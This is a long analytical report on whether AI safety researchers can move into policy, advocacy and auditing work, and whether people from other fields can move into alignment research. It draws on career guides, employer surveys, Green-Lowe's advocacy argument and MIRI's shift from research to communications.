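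To find that out, an employer could compare former researchers with colleagues from government who have held similar jobs for the same length of time. MATS's interviewees wanted fellows to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering skills such as research taste, communication and independence. If programmes adopted this, someone could check which scores predict success in policy. People who choose to move into policy probably expect to be good at it, so the results would apply less well to researchers who have never considered moving.

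The quickest improvement would be to ask employers about trade-offs, which the 2018 survey nearly did. Eighteen leaders estimated how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, should pay to add a person with certain abilities to the community. The median was $2.5 million both for someone who could get a technical AI safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and for someone who could get an AI-related job as a senior security staffer in the US government. The mean was about $3.3 million for the researcher and about $11.8 million for the government staffer, presumably because a few respondents gave very high figures for the staffer.

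In the earlier invented example, the researcher should stay in research if the two kinds of work are equally valuable, but might be right to move if policy work is three times as valuable. The median answer supports staying, while the mean supports moving. Neither deserves much weight, because 80,000 Hours found the answers difficult to interpret. The question also left out whether the researcher could do the government job.

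In the 2024 forum survey, Rethink Priorities asked two questions that surveyors could adapt: how much money would compensate an organisation for hiring its second-choice applicant instead of its first, and how much would compensate it for leaving the post empty. For a senior post, the averages were about $455,000 and $1.45 million. By these averages, the second choice is worth roughly two-thirds as much as the first, though several respondents found the questions confusing.

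Nobody asked employers where their second-choice applicant came from. A survey could ask a policy organisation how much money it would want to accept its best applicant from alignment research instead of its best applicant from government, and ask a research team the same about its best applicant from policy and its best researcher. The policy organisation might want $50,000, while the research team might rather leave its post empty. Those answers would be better evidence of whether one kind of applicant can replace the other than another ranking of scarce skills, though they would still be guesses for any employer who has never hired from the other field.

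## Can machine-learning researchers do policy work?

There is little evidence on how well researchers perform in policy jobs, but several organisations urge technical people to apply for them. They mostly recommend jobs in technical governance, governance research and government, where researchers would use more of their existing skills than in lobbying or campaigning.

### The case for moving

In March 2024, the charity 80,000 Hours worried in *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* that its enthusiasm for safety research had made research look like the main path for technical readers, and that they might underrate what they could do in policy. By 2026 its advice had become stronger. Its guide *Technical governance* says there are far more technical policy roles than people qualified to fill them, though it gives no figures for either.

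*Techies Wanted*, an essay written between mid-2024 and early 2025 by a contractor for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives examples of what goes wrong when policymaking lacks people with technical expertise. President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to create guidance for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it was still unclear what the guidance should contain. Some influential policymakers didn't know what "open sourcing" meant, or that people can easily remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). One reportedly came to favour restricting the release of some models after learning that fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. The story is second-hand and names nobody. If it's accurate, the policymaker changed their mind because of a single fact that a great many people could have supplied.

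Academics make a similar case in *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which compares policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of machine-learning research. They found that many rules assume tools that don't exist, such as a way to verify whether someone is training a large model. Technical people could help decide which risks deserve attention, turn broad goals into precise requirements and check whether companies comply. The paper also cites 2017 data showing that fewer than 1% of new US AI PhDs went into government, while over 65% went to the private sector. Those data predate the government institutes that now test AI models. They also reflect what graduates chose, so they are weak evidence of how good those graduates would have been at government work.

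Some of these sources are less independent than they look, so their agreement shouldn't count as several separate opinions, though they may well be right. Open Philanthropy commissioned *Techies Wanted* and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Lennart Heim, a hardware engineer who moved into AI governance and encourages others to do the same, commented on drafts of the 2026 guide, and the 2024 article refers readers to his writing.

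### How one specification got a chip past the rules

The US chip export rules of October 2022 are a good example of a policy that needed more technical skill. They restricted chips above a certain level of performance. Within months, as 80,000 Hours tells it, Nvidia had a new chip on the market for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to escape the restriction. The rule had set its threshold for bandwidth badly, and the government took about a year to fix it, according to TBPN Digest's *RAND Researcher on DeepSeek's Real Lesson* (2025). (This is an automatic summary of an interview and gets the researcher's name wrong, so it deserves little trust on finer points.)

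Bandwidth here means the rate at which chips pass data to one another. Companies train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so regulators might use a bandwidth limit to single out chips for training. If a rule covers only chips that are fast at both calculating and exchanging data, a manufacturer can lower the bandwidth, leave the calculating speed alone and sell a chip that is still very useful for training. Whoever drafts the rule has to know how much the slower connection would hurt the buyer, and can't get that from a specification sheet.

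In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim described the problem of choosing which chip specification a rule should use, and where to set the threshold, to dampen a race to build AI. He said that policy writers need figures such as how many chips a training run uses and how they are connected, but that people at AI companies often can't share them. A machine-learning researcher who has trained large models would know many of these figures, but may not be free to share them even after leaving the company.

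The example supports hiring technical people, but the first hire would probably be a chip engineer, since someone who studies deception in language models might also have missed the loophole. Reuel and colleagues describe a similar failure in aviation. The US regulator had engineers, but they didn't fully understand the software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes, so it carried a low-risk label and escaped closer scrutiny.

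Technical skill also cannot settle what a government wants. Choosing a better threshold for restricting chips does not stop the government from licensing their sale. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close another gap, which let companies use restricted chips remotely through cloud services. In the same month, new licensing reopened a path for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

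### What carries over and what doesn't

80,000 Hours thinks technical governance research needs many of the same skills as AI safety research. Fewer of those skills carry over to other policy jobs. The table combines 80,000 Hours' guides with *Techies Wanted*, and its last column includes some guesswork.

| Job | What a machine-learning researcher already has | What they would probably have to learn |
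|---|---|---|
| Technical governance research | Most of the skills, including programming and designing experiments | Which questions policymakers need answered |
| Think-tank research | More technical knowledge than most posts require | Writing for officials, and how government works |
| Job in a federal agency | An understanding of the technology | Getting things done in a bureaucracy |
| Congressional staff job | Technical knowledge that few other staffers have | Party politics, legislation and several unrelated subjects |

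Few of these jobs require a leading researcher. 80,000 Hours reports that even a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, and that explaining technical ideas clearly often matters more than doing frontier research. According to *Techies Wanted*, think tank jobs require roughly a computer science degree with a couple of AI classes, or a couple of years at a machine-learning start-up.

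Both sources present the low technical requirements as encouraging, but they also weaken the case for moving established researchers into policy. If a think tank would be happy with a computer science graduate, it can choose from a very large number of people, hardly any of whom would otherwise have led an alignment team. An experienced researcher would have more technical skill than the job needs and would still have to learn the rest of it as a beginner.

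80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says policy staff need to know which agencies do what, how bills pass, who the key staffers are and what is politically possible. They learn much of this on the job, and governance employers also told MATS this. Staff also need to earn people's trust, because politicians can't study every subject and rely on advisers they know. It isn't unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington to have 20 to 30 informal coffee chats.

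*Techies Wanted* says most of the roles it covers need neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills. This is partly because it covers a wide range of jobs, including research on chip security. But it says even congressional staff need only adequate social and political skills, while 80,000 Hours says that in government jobs these political and relationship-building skills matter as much as expertise. *Techies Wanted* was written for people who had already decided they weren't "politics people", and may be too reassuring. The stricter advice from 80,000 Hours fits better with what employers told MATS.

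### Questions that nobody has defined

The 2023 interviews mentioned in Zurek's review were with a small number of people hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All the organisations wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals. This requires judging whether a policy is a good idea and working out what a particular official would have to do to carry it out, and few people can do both.

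The interviewer also asked two people about technical work for governance, and reported a particular shortage of researchers who can answer poorly defined questions. One example was how good decentralised training (training a model on computers in many places instead of in one data centre) will get. Before running any experiment, someone has to decide what "good" means, such as cheap enough for a criminal group or fast enough to make a rule about large data centres pointless. These would be quite different projects, and choosing between them takes strategic judgment as well as technical knowledge.

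An organisation can pay an outside researcher with no particular interest in governance to answer a well-defined question. A vague question is harder to contract out, because clarifying it is part of the work.

This ability sounds much like the "research taste" that technical employers told MATS they had trouble finding. If it is the same thing, the technical people governance employers most lack are also the ones alignment teams can least spare. The evidence is thin, since the finding seems to come from two conversations held about three years ago. But it would explain why governance employers can be short of technical people even though a modest degree is enough for many of their jobs.

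The people hiring also noticed weaknesses in junior researchers that more technical training wouldn't fix. Some knew too little about how policymaking works or about the relevant law, and weak writing held some back. The interviewer thought most people could improve their writing faster than their reasoning.

### Two people who moved

Heim used to develop embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices, and had little exposure to policy. He thought AI was important, but as a hardware engineer he could only see himself building better AI chips, which seemed harmful. Then he noticed how fast the computing power used to train AI systems was growing, and found that almost nobody was studying what that meant. By 2023 he was working on the subject at the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he continued this work from January 2024 to December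 2025 at RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government. He told Wiblin and Harris that much of his work had been talking to technical specialists, working out what their knowledge meant for governance and explaining it to policy people.

Heim's move into policy evidently worked, but it is weak evidence about alignment researchers. He came from hardware, so his move took nobody away from alignment research, and he happened to know about what export controls restrict. He also started when hardly anyone else was doing this work. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) put attendance at a Washington conference on technical AI policy at 200 to 300, though he still thought the field needed more people. A newcomer would now have to look harder for an important subject that nobody else is working on.

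Heim believes it is easier to learn technical subjects before governance than the other way round. That is plausible, but he has only tried learning the technical subjects first.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had a much shorter career in government. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models, and then replaced him. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was replaced during onboarding. A department official said it had decided on a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Burns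 had lasted four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

If the *Post* is right, Burns's removal was unrelated to his ability to do the job. Working at a leading AI company is one of the best ways to learn how to judge AI models, but in this case it was a political liability. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months, so the position was also hard to keep for someone from a different background.

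### Who can take the jobs, and what they give up

80,000 Hours warns that jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and that someone who has donated to one party may have to stay with it. Political appointees usually lose their jobs when the White House changes hands. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, though many think tanks hire non-citizens. Some jobs need a security clearance, which can take many months, and illegal drug use, including marijuana, can disqualify an applicant.

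Pay is another obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, whose guide gives no figures, AI companies pay technical staff much more than think tanks or governments do, and the gap widens with seniority. Senior researchers, whom officials might be more willing to listen to, would therefore take the largest pay cut. Reuel and colleagues add that academics who take on policy work may progress more slowly towards tenure.

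The daily work may also disappoint. 80,000 Hours cautions that people in some "technical" governance roles spend more time writing and talking about technology than building it. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that a compiler engineer who moved into governance would no longer be engineering compilers. *Techies Wanted* predicts that much of the work in most executive branch jobs will have nothing to do with AI risk. Some people will prefer policy work to engineering. But research skills probably fade without practice, especially in such a fast-changing field, so a researcher who spends three years writing memos can't count on returning at the same level.

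A fellowship lets someone try policy work before committing to it. TechCongress puts technical people in Congress, Horizon offers another route into US policy jobs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI runs three-month research fellowships. In 2023 Heim had the impression, though he gave no figures, that many TechCongress fellows don't stay, because working somewhere like Google is much more comfortable. If he was right, the programme may be recruiting people who can do policy work but don't want to keep doing it on those terms, and better pay might help more than better training.

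Some people who want to move into policy don't get that far. When Open Philanthropy invited applications for career-transition grants, a commenter with a purely technical background found the policy world hard to navigate and wrote that the relevant fellowships seemed flooded with good applicants. Yet employers are desperate for technical people. Perhaps they want technical people who already have some policy experience, and there are too few places to get it. Open Philanthropy was also looking for people from other fields. Three of its 12 example profiles were from computing: a hardware engineer, a machine-learning researcher and an information security specialist. The others included a lawyer, an economist and a policy professional with years in Washington.

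### The case for staying in technical work

*Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay by someone at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, argues that technical people who go into politics give up their main comparative advantage and compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. It recommends that they instead build technology that makes regulation possible. For example, infrared imaging made huge methane leaks from oil and gas operations measurable from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. The equivalents for AI might be standard tests for deception, or ways for auditors to examine a model without being able to copy it.

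The essay suggests joining Transluce, which would benefit if readers took this advice. The work is also a form of technical governance, so an alignment researcher who followed the advice would still be leaving alignment research. Both sides of the disagreement over whether policy is crowded or short of people could be right, because Washington has plenty of political operators but few of them can read a machine-learning paper.

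The more serious objection is the loss to research, which is already short of senior people to supervise juniors. A policy job would have to be very valuable and very hard for anyone else to do to justify taking a senior researcher. Running a government testing centre might qualify, but a think-tank job that a computer science graduate could do would not.

Researchers can also help without leaving research. Reuel and colleagues suggest serving on scientific panels, spending a sabbatical on policy, responding to government consultations or helping to write technical standards. The policymaker who hadn't known about fine-tuning needed a short explanation, which a researcher could have given in an afternoon.

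A different worry is that technical people might have too much influence. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) accepts that AI policy needs some technical expertise but warns that policy led only by technologists will have blind spots. This is a reason against putting researchers in sole charge, but few of the people encouraging them to move into policy are asking for that. Reuel and colleagues, for example, want them to work alongside lawyers and social scientists.

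### Will outside auditors need the same people?

In September 2026 six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In early December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire one by the end of the month and to form internal teams to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

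This will almost certainly increase demand for people who can test AI models, but the size of the increase depends on what the auditors do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluators measure what a model can do or look for bad behaviour, while others assess a company's safety procedures. Machine-learning researchers are well suited to testing models, but auditors don't need them for much of the work of assessing procedures.

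If each company's audit occupied ten technical people (an invented figure), the total would be 60, or a tenth of the 600 people McAleese counted in technical AI safety. The real increase could be smaller, because several companies might share an auditor and some of the 600 already do this work. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the handful of small groups the companies are seeking help from. METR, at least, was already struggling to hire. The new internal teams will need people too, though the companies can move existing staff into them.

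Auditors also can't rely on people who only follow a checklist, because the science is too immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who led the 2024 position paper, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Each auditor will need someone to decide what is worth testing and what the results mean. Good alignment researchers have practice at this, so auditors and alignment teams will probably compete for them.

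However, nobody has settled who will fund the accord's auditors or how much access they will get, CNBC reported in October. Two former OpenAI employees said they believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If the companies give auditors little access, the auditors will have less use for skilled researchers, who can't run demanding experiments on a model they can barely use.

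## Can researchers do the work of lobbyists, organizers and communicators?

Some AI safety researchers have become prominent advocates, but most of the day-to-day work of advocacy has little to do with research. When MIRI switched from alignment research to communications and policy, its two best-known thinkers became its public speakers and its theory team left. It recruited new people for much of the remaining work.

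### What advocates do

Making a good argument is only part of an advocate's job, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a career guide that draws on anonymous advice from people in the field. Advocates also have to know who will make a decision and whom that person listens to. The table lists the four kinds of work the guide describes. The last column is this report's judgement, because 80,000 Hours doesn't rate alignment researchers separately.

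| Work | What it involves | What an alignment researcher would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting decision-makers | Negotiating support for a bill or amendment with legislators and their staff | Authority on technical points, but few contacts |
| Building coalitions | Finding a position that groups with different concerns will all support | Very little |
| Organizing supporters | Recruiting volunteers, running protests and call-in campaigns | Very little |
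| Public communication | Explaining the risks to journalists and a general audience | Knowledge of the subject, often in more detail than the audience wants |

80,000 Hours thinks the best preparation for these jobs is working for an elected official or in the executive branch, followed by public relations or communications. Campaigning on another subject, such as data privacy or animal welfare, is also useful. Research experience can make an advocate more credible, but employers don't usually require it. Some advocates said applicants overestimate how much expertise they need. The charity suggests that people without relevant experience spend about a year in a job such as legislative staffing or lobbying.

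Some advocates try to influence AI companies instead of governments. Their audience includes the companies' employees, and an alignment researcher would know how those people think and probably know a few of them personally. A research background may help more in this work than in any other kind of advocacy.

Passing SB-53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, required other skills. State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB-1047, would have made companies test their models before release and held them liable for certain harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and set up a panel, which recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's office and several advocacy groups, including Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, then worked on a second bill based on those recommendations. To keep the bill advancing, Wiener's team limited it to the largest companies and dropped a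 requirement for outside audits.

An alignment researcher could have explained what California would lose without the audits, but somebody also had to judge whether the weaker bill was still worth passing and whether the governor would sign it. 80,000 Hours warns that people probably wouldn't enjoy advocacy if they would be unhappy with incremental progress or with tailoring their message to people who disagree with them, and some researchers would hate it for those reasons.

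### One carpenter and five surveyors

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, has made perhaps the most forceful case for turning researchers into advocates. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) argued that AI safety had three governance researchers for every advocate in the US, and that advocates should outnumber researchers instead. He had a stake in this, since most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group.

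Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He went through organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people mostly by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher, for example, and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors and everybody who worked on technical alignment. He didn't publish the list but offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

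His other exclusions have little effect on the ratio. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Adding the 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers would then raise it to 3.4. The bigger uncertainty is how well job titles describe the work people do.

Green-Lowe explains why the ratio matters by comparing advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. If a thousand people have a year to build houses on a large site, one of them should be a full-time surveyor, because a good layout helps all the others. If there are only two people, both should build, since they will finish a couple of houses at most and hardly need a layout. If there were one carpenter and five surveyors, Green-Lowe would retrain a surveyor, even a brilliant one who needed six months to learn carpentry,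 because a second carpenter would add more in the remaining six months than another surveyor would in a year.

Retraining works if a surveyor can become a decent carpenter in six months. Suppose, for illustration, that a carpenter builds two houses a year. A retrained surveyor who is just as good adds one house in the first year, and one who is a tenth as good adds a tenth of a house. Even a tenth of a house is an improvement if the fifth surveyor was contributing nothing. However, the example leaves out the builder's option of advertising for a carpenter.

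Green-Lowe's argument also assumes that research only helps by making advocates more effective. That is too strict for governance research, because officials sometimes read papers without a lobbyist's help. It doesn't fit alignment research at all, since an AI company can adopt a new safety technique without anyone lobbying for it. Green-Lowe agrees that companies will adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invents them, and says he has no complaint about technical research. So his argument gives alignment researchers no particular reason to change jobs.

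### Advocacy on the side

Many researchers already brief officials occasionally, but Green-Lowe thinks this achieves little. He makes what he considers generous assumptions, that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates. Together they would do the work of ten advocates (200 × 0.1 × 0.5), which would still leave nearly three researchers for every advocate.

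He has several reasons for thinking part-timers are less effective. A full-time advocate can try out a pitch many times, watch how politicians react and improve it, while a researcher may give only a couple of pitches before politicians move on to another subject. An organisation that lobbies all year can also justify an office near the Capitol and expensive databases of congressional staff. He also suspects that researchers overestimate their influence, and suggests they ask themselves which officials they have spoken to this month and what those officials will now do differently.

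These are reasonable points, but the figure of one half is a guess. It is also an average, and researchers vary widely. Somebody who has designed a way to verify what a chip is doing may be the only person who can answer an official's question about it, and then an hour of their time is worth more than an hour of a lobbyist's. Green-Lowe doesn't dismiss part-time work entirely. He asks researchers who have spent four weeks on a paper to spend another eight hours getting it to someone with the power to act on it.

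### The problem of temperament

Green-Lowe's view of temperament is in tension with his main proposal that as many governance researchers as possible become advocates. He says the best advocates are usually extroverts who like keeping in touch with lots of strangers and can quickly tell what they are feeling. He thinks these traits are uncommon among people who chose research, which involves long hours of reading and writing alone. If temperament matters a great deal, many researchers who become advocates will be bad at it, and if it doesn't, he has one less reason to dismiss researchers who do advocacy part-time.

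Green-Lowe could reply that even a mediocre advocate is currently more useful than a good researcher. At one point he supposes that a high-quality advocate is ten times as valuable as a high-quality researcher. If so, a high-quality researcher who became a fifth as good as a high-quality advocate would be twice as valuable as before (10 × 0.2 = 2), and switching would make sense for anyone who became more than a tenth as good. But the factor of ten is only a supposition, and if it is actually four, the same researcher should stay in research (4 × 0.2 = 0.8).

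As in the example of the invented researcher and campaigner, if advocacy is very valuable, that also strengthens the case for hiring somebody who is already good at it. An outside hire costs a salary, plus about 20% if a headhunter finds them, so converting a researcher is the better option only for an organisation that is very short of money.

Green-Lowe recommends headhunters too. He spent all of 2024 hiring a team of ten, one or two at a time, and blames the slow pace on a small and uncertain budget. He says experienced advocates often have families and mortgages and won't join a group that may run out of money, so he wants donors to commit funds for several years. There are certainly people to recruit, since Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, more than five for every AI safety advocate in his count. It is much less clear how many would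 switch sides, probably for less pay.

For researchers who do want to move, he proposes something like debate coaching, in which they would practise explaining their views aloud to less technical people. He thinks about four hours of training is enough to stop well-meaning people from sounding partisan, and that anyone who can hold a civil conversation can avoid doing harm. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, warning that one badly run meeting can make it harder for other groups to get in. Even researchers who avoid doing harm may not be effective advocates.

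Green-Lowe's experience in Congress suggests that some of the work is fairly basic. In one month, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The director of another office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Researchers could help with questions like these, but so could a former congressional aide who had taken a short course on AI. His stories are good evidence that Congress needs more visitors who know about AI, but much weaker evidence that those visitors should be researchers.

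### Money moves more easily than people

A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* raised a different objection. Donors can give money to either AI research or advocacy, the reader wrote, but very few people have the talent for both, so most can't switch their time from one to the other. Green-Lowe answered that he was only comparing advocacy with governance research. The reader, who hadn't read the earlier posts in the series, read one and agreed with him.

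Neither of them returned to the claim about talent. The reader gave no evidence for it, but one can test it by looking at organisations that move their budgets from alignment research to advocacy. If the reader is right, these organisations will end up with different staff, whereas if the two groups share a talent pool, most of the researchers should be able to stay and take the new jobs.

### What happened at MIRI

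MIRI's history comes close to this experiment. The organization concentrated on alignment research from 2013, but by late 2020 its leaders thought their main research effort had largely failed. In 2023 they put policy and communications first. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

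One reader of MIRI's announcement welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could adapt, since the new work might need quite different skills. MIRI recorded what happened to these staff in several posts, including *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024).

| Person or team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior researcher and co-founder | Public speaker and co-author of MIRI's 2025 book |
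| Nate Soares | Chief executive | President, public speaker and co-author of the book |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | Chief executive, who also meets policymakers |
| Peter Barnett | Researcher who had co-written a report on misalignment | Technical governance researcher |
| Agent Foundations team | Theoretical alignment research | Left MIRI in mid-2024 |
| Lisa Thiergart | New senior hire | Manager of the research programme |
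| Gretta Duleba | New senior hire | Manager of communications |
| Harlan Stewart | Formerly a researcher at AI Impacts and a maths and programming instructor | Communications staff |

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best examples of alignment researchers who became communicators. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025), which was raising money at the time, reports that members of Congress told the institute the book had influenced their thinking.

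Yudkowsky and Soares, though, had experience that a typical alignment researcher lacks. Yudkowsky helped found MIRI in 2000, and from about 2006 to 2012 the institute worked mainly on building communities of people interested in existential risk. He had therefore spent many years explaining his ideas to people outside research before he wrote for *TIME* in 2023. Soares had been running the institute.

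Bourgon previously ran MIRI's operations, yet senators invited him and fifteen others to a forum on AI risk in December 2023, and he testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025. His technical colleagues' reputation presumably helped him gain access to legislators, so an organisation known for its research may not have to send a researcher to speak to them.

MIRI sent researchers too. At the end of 2025 it reported that Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance team had done most of its work with policymakers and national security officials. People in government and at think tanks had said they found the team's papers useful. This counts somewhat against Green-Lowe's low opinion of advocacy by researchers. But MIRI also wanted more spokespeople and staff with policy experience, so it apparently didn't think its researchers could do everything. MIRI is also not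 a full test of lobbying, because its charitable status limits how far it can push for particular policies.

The Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of intelligent agents, did not make the change. MIRI reported in 2024 that its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separately funded group before deciding to part ways with it. One member, Abram Demski, spent part of that year applying for grants and jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research rather than change direction.

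He took the advice. Demski later joined a new theory team at Resolution with Scott Garrabrant, another former member of the MIRI team, and Jeremy Gillen, who had written the misalignment report with Barnett. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that slowing or stopping the race to superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety research. Gillen does the research anyway, which is consistent with that view if other people have a comparative advantage in advocacy.

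Thiergart applied the same idea to the whole institute in a dissenting note to MIRI's strategy update, arguing that research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that would support regulation, and arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies instead of the general public. A researcher would probably be better at persuading these audiences than the public. MIRI partly took this approach by building up its technical governance team, but its leaders also wanted to reach the public, and for that they mostly needed people who weren't researchers.

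MIRI took time to find people for its communications team. Its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024) described much of the year as a period of hiring and training. When a reader complained that the update said almost nothing about what MIRI had done, a member of the communications team replied that much of their energy had gone into "revving up". MIRI had about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, so lack of money doesn't explain the delay. By December 2025, the communications team had roughly seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

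MIRI then tried to hire two to eight more people. The jobs included a media outreach director to build a network of journalists and influencers, a social media manager, and an analyst to find out which messages confused people. MIRI expected most salaries to fall between $80,000 and $160,000, but it also invited national media figures worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. None of the job descriptions call for alignment research experience.

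By mid-2026, MIRI had a fairly clear division of labour. MIRI reported in its June newsletter that Soares had taken part in a panel debate and given two long interviews, while writers and analysts were producing a daily AI news service. The technical governance team had six papers accepted at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

MIRI's experience mostly supports the doubt that people can move between these kinds of work. A few exceptional people became public advocates, at least one researcher moved to technical governance, and the theorists kept doing theory. Some of the theorists may not have wanted to do anything else, so the outcome isn't purely a measure of ability.

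### Cold emails to legislators

Researchers who want to lobby usually lack contacts, but the campaign group ControlAI has tried lobbying without any. It reported that cold emails to British legislators led to 60 meetings and 20 signatures in support of its campaign. In Canada, a single employee, Samuel Buteau, used the group's methods to persuade members of several parties to sign a statement. Parliament later held hearings on the risks of superintelligence.

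This is encouraging for anyone who assumed they would need ten years in politics before a legislator would meet them. However, legislators who answer a cold email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's party. The British totals also don't distinguish between meetings led by former engineers and those led by former parliamentary aides, so they can't settle whether researchers make good lobbyists. They are better evidence that a group can get a first meeting without knowing anyone.

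If getting started is that easy, it is odd that more technical people haven't tried. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one commenter thought that very few were willing to reconsider their careers, or that they didn't know how to. The commenter also saw a shortage of advanced training. If the commenter is right, the obstacle is at least partly unwillingness, which donors can't fix just by paying for more advocacy jobs.

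### The insider's advantage

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Advocates had been giving similar warnings for years, but Coxon's carried extra weight because it came from an insider who had given up a job at one of the companies.

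That kind of credibility is different from skill at advocacy. Coxon could get the public's attention without knowing how a Senate committee works, but turning that attention into a law would take that knowledge, or help from someone who had it. A resignation also makes news only once, whereas a lobbyist may have to visit the same office every few weeks for two years. Coxon may be good at that too, but the reaction to the resignation doesn't show whether that's so.

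In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who leave won't necessarily become advocates. Joe Benton and Josh Engels left that autumn for the evaluator METR, where they could keep doing technical work. Two people are far too few to estimate how often leavers do this, but their choice makes sense, since most of what they already know is useful there.

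Researchers who leave an AI company can usually speak more freely, but they can no longer influence it by threatening to quit. 80,000 Hours points out that employees of AI companies have a lot of leverage because their skills are so rare. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google staff signed a letter that halted the company's use of AI for military targeting, although Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes.

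Some experts do both research and advocacy, and 80,000 Hours names Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as examples. An advocacy group can take up little of their time by having a lobbyist arrange the meeting, decide what to ask for and follow up. The researcher joins only for the hour when a legislator wants to hear from someone who has built these systems.

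## Can people from law, policy or campaigning do alignment research?

Most people in law, policy and campaigning lack the technical skills for alignment research and would need a long time to learn them. A few people from philosophy and social science have moved into the field, some by retraining and others by choosing problems where their existing knowledge was useful.

### The view that people can only move one way

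The usual view in AI safety is that technical people can learn non-technical jobs, but not the reverse. Two commenters said this bluntly in a 2025 online discussion of a post about how AI safety favours researchers. The post described two hypothetical applicants for a senior management job. One had done the MATS fellowship, become a researcher and risen to research manager. The other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company and had discovered AI safety mid-career.

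The first commenter, who had done a lot of hiring, would choose the researcher. They could train a researcher to be an adequate people manager, as they had done before, but couldn't give the MBA enough technical understanding to prioritize projects well. The post's author said this had changed their mind.

The second, a former civil servant who now does research in mathematics, agreed, and said that employers can teach leadership during normal work by giving someone gradually bigger responsibilities and feedback. To learn the technical side, a non-technical leader might have to spend five years studying something they hate full-time, and the commenter said no employer can support that. The commenter had once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation. The students made the usual beginner mistakes but couldn't work out why, and all of them dropped out.

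Software companies seem to have had similar experiences. An article on LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, says non-technical managers of engineers can succeed, but its author has seen this only once or twice. Those who succeed are remarkably good at sensing whom to trust, and usually know the business extremely well. They also tend to get promoted quickly, because hands-on engineering skill matters less in senior roles.

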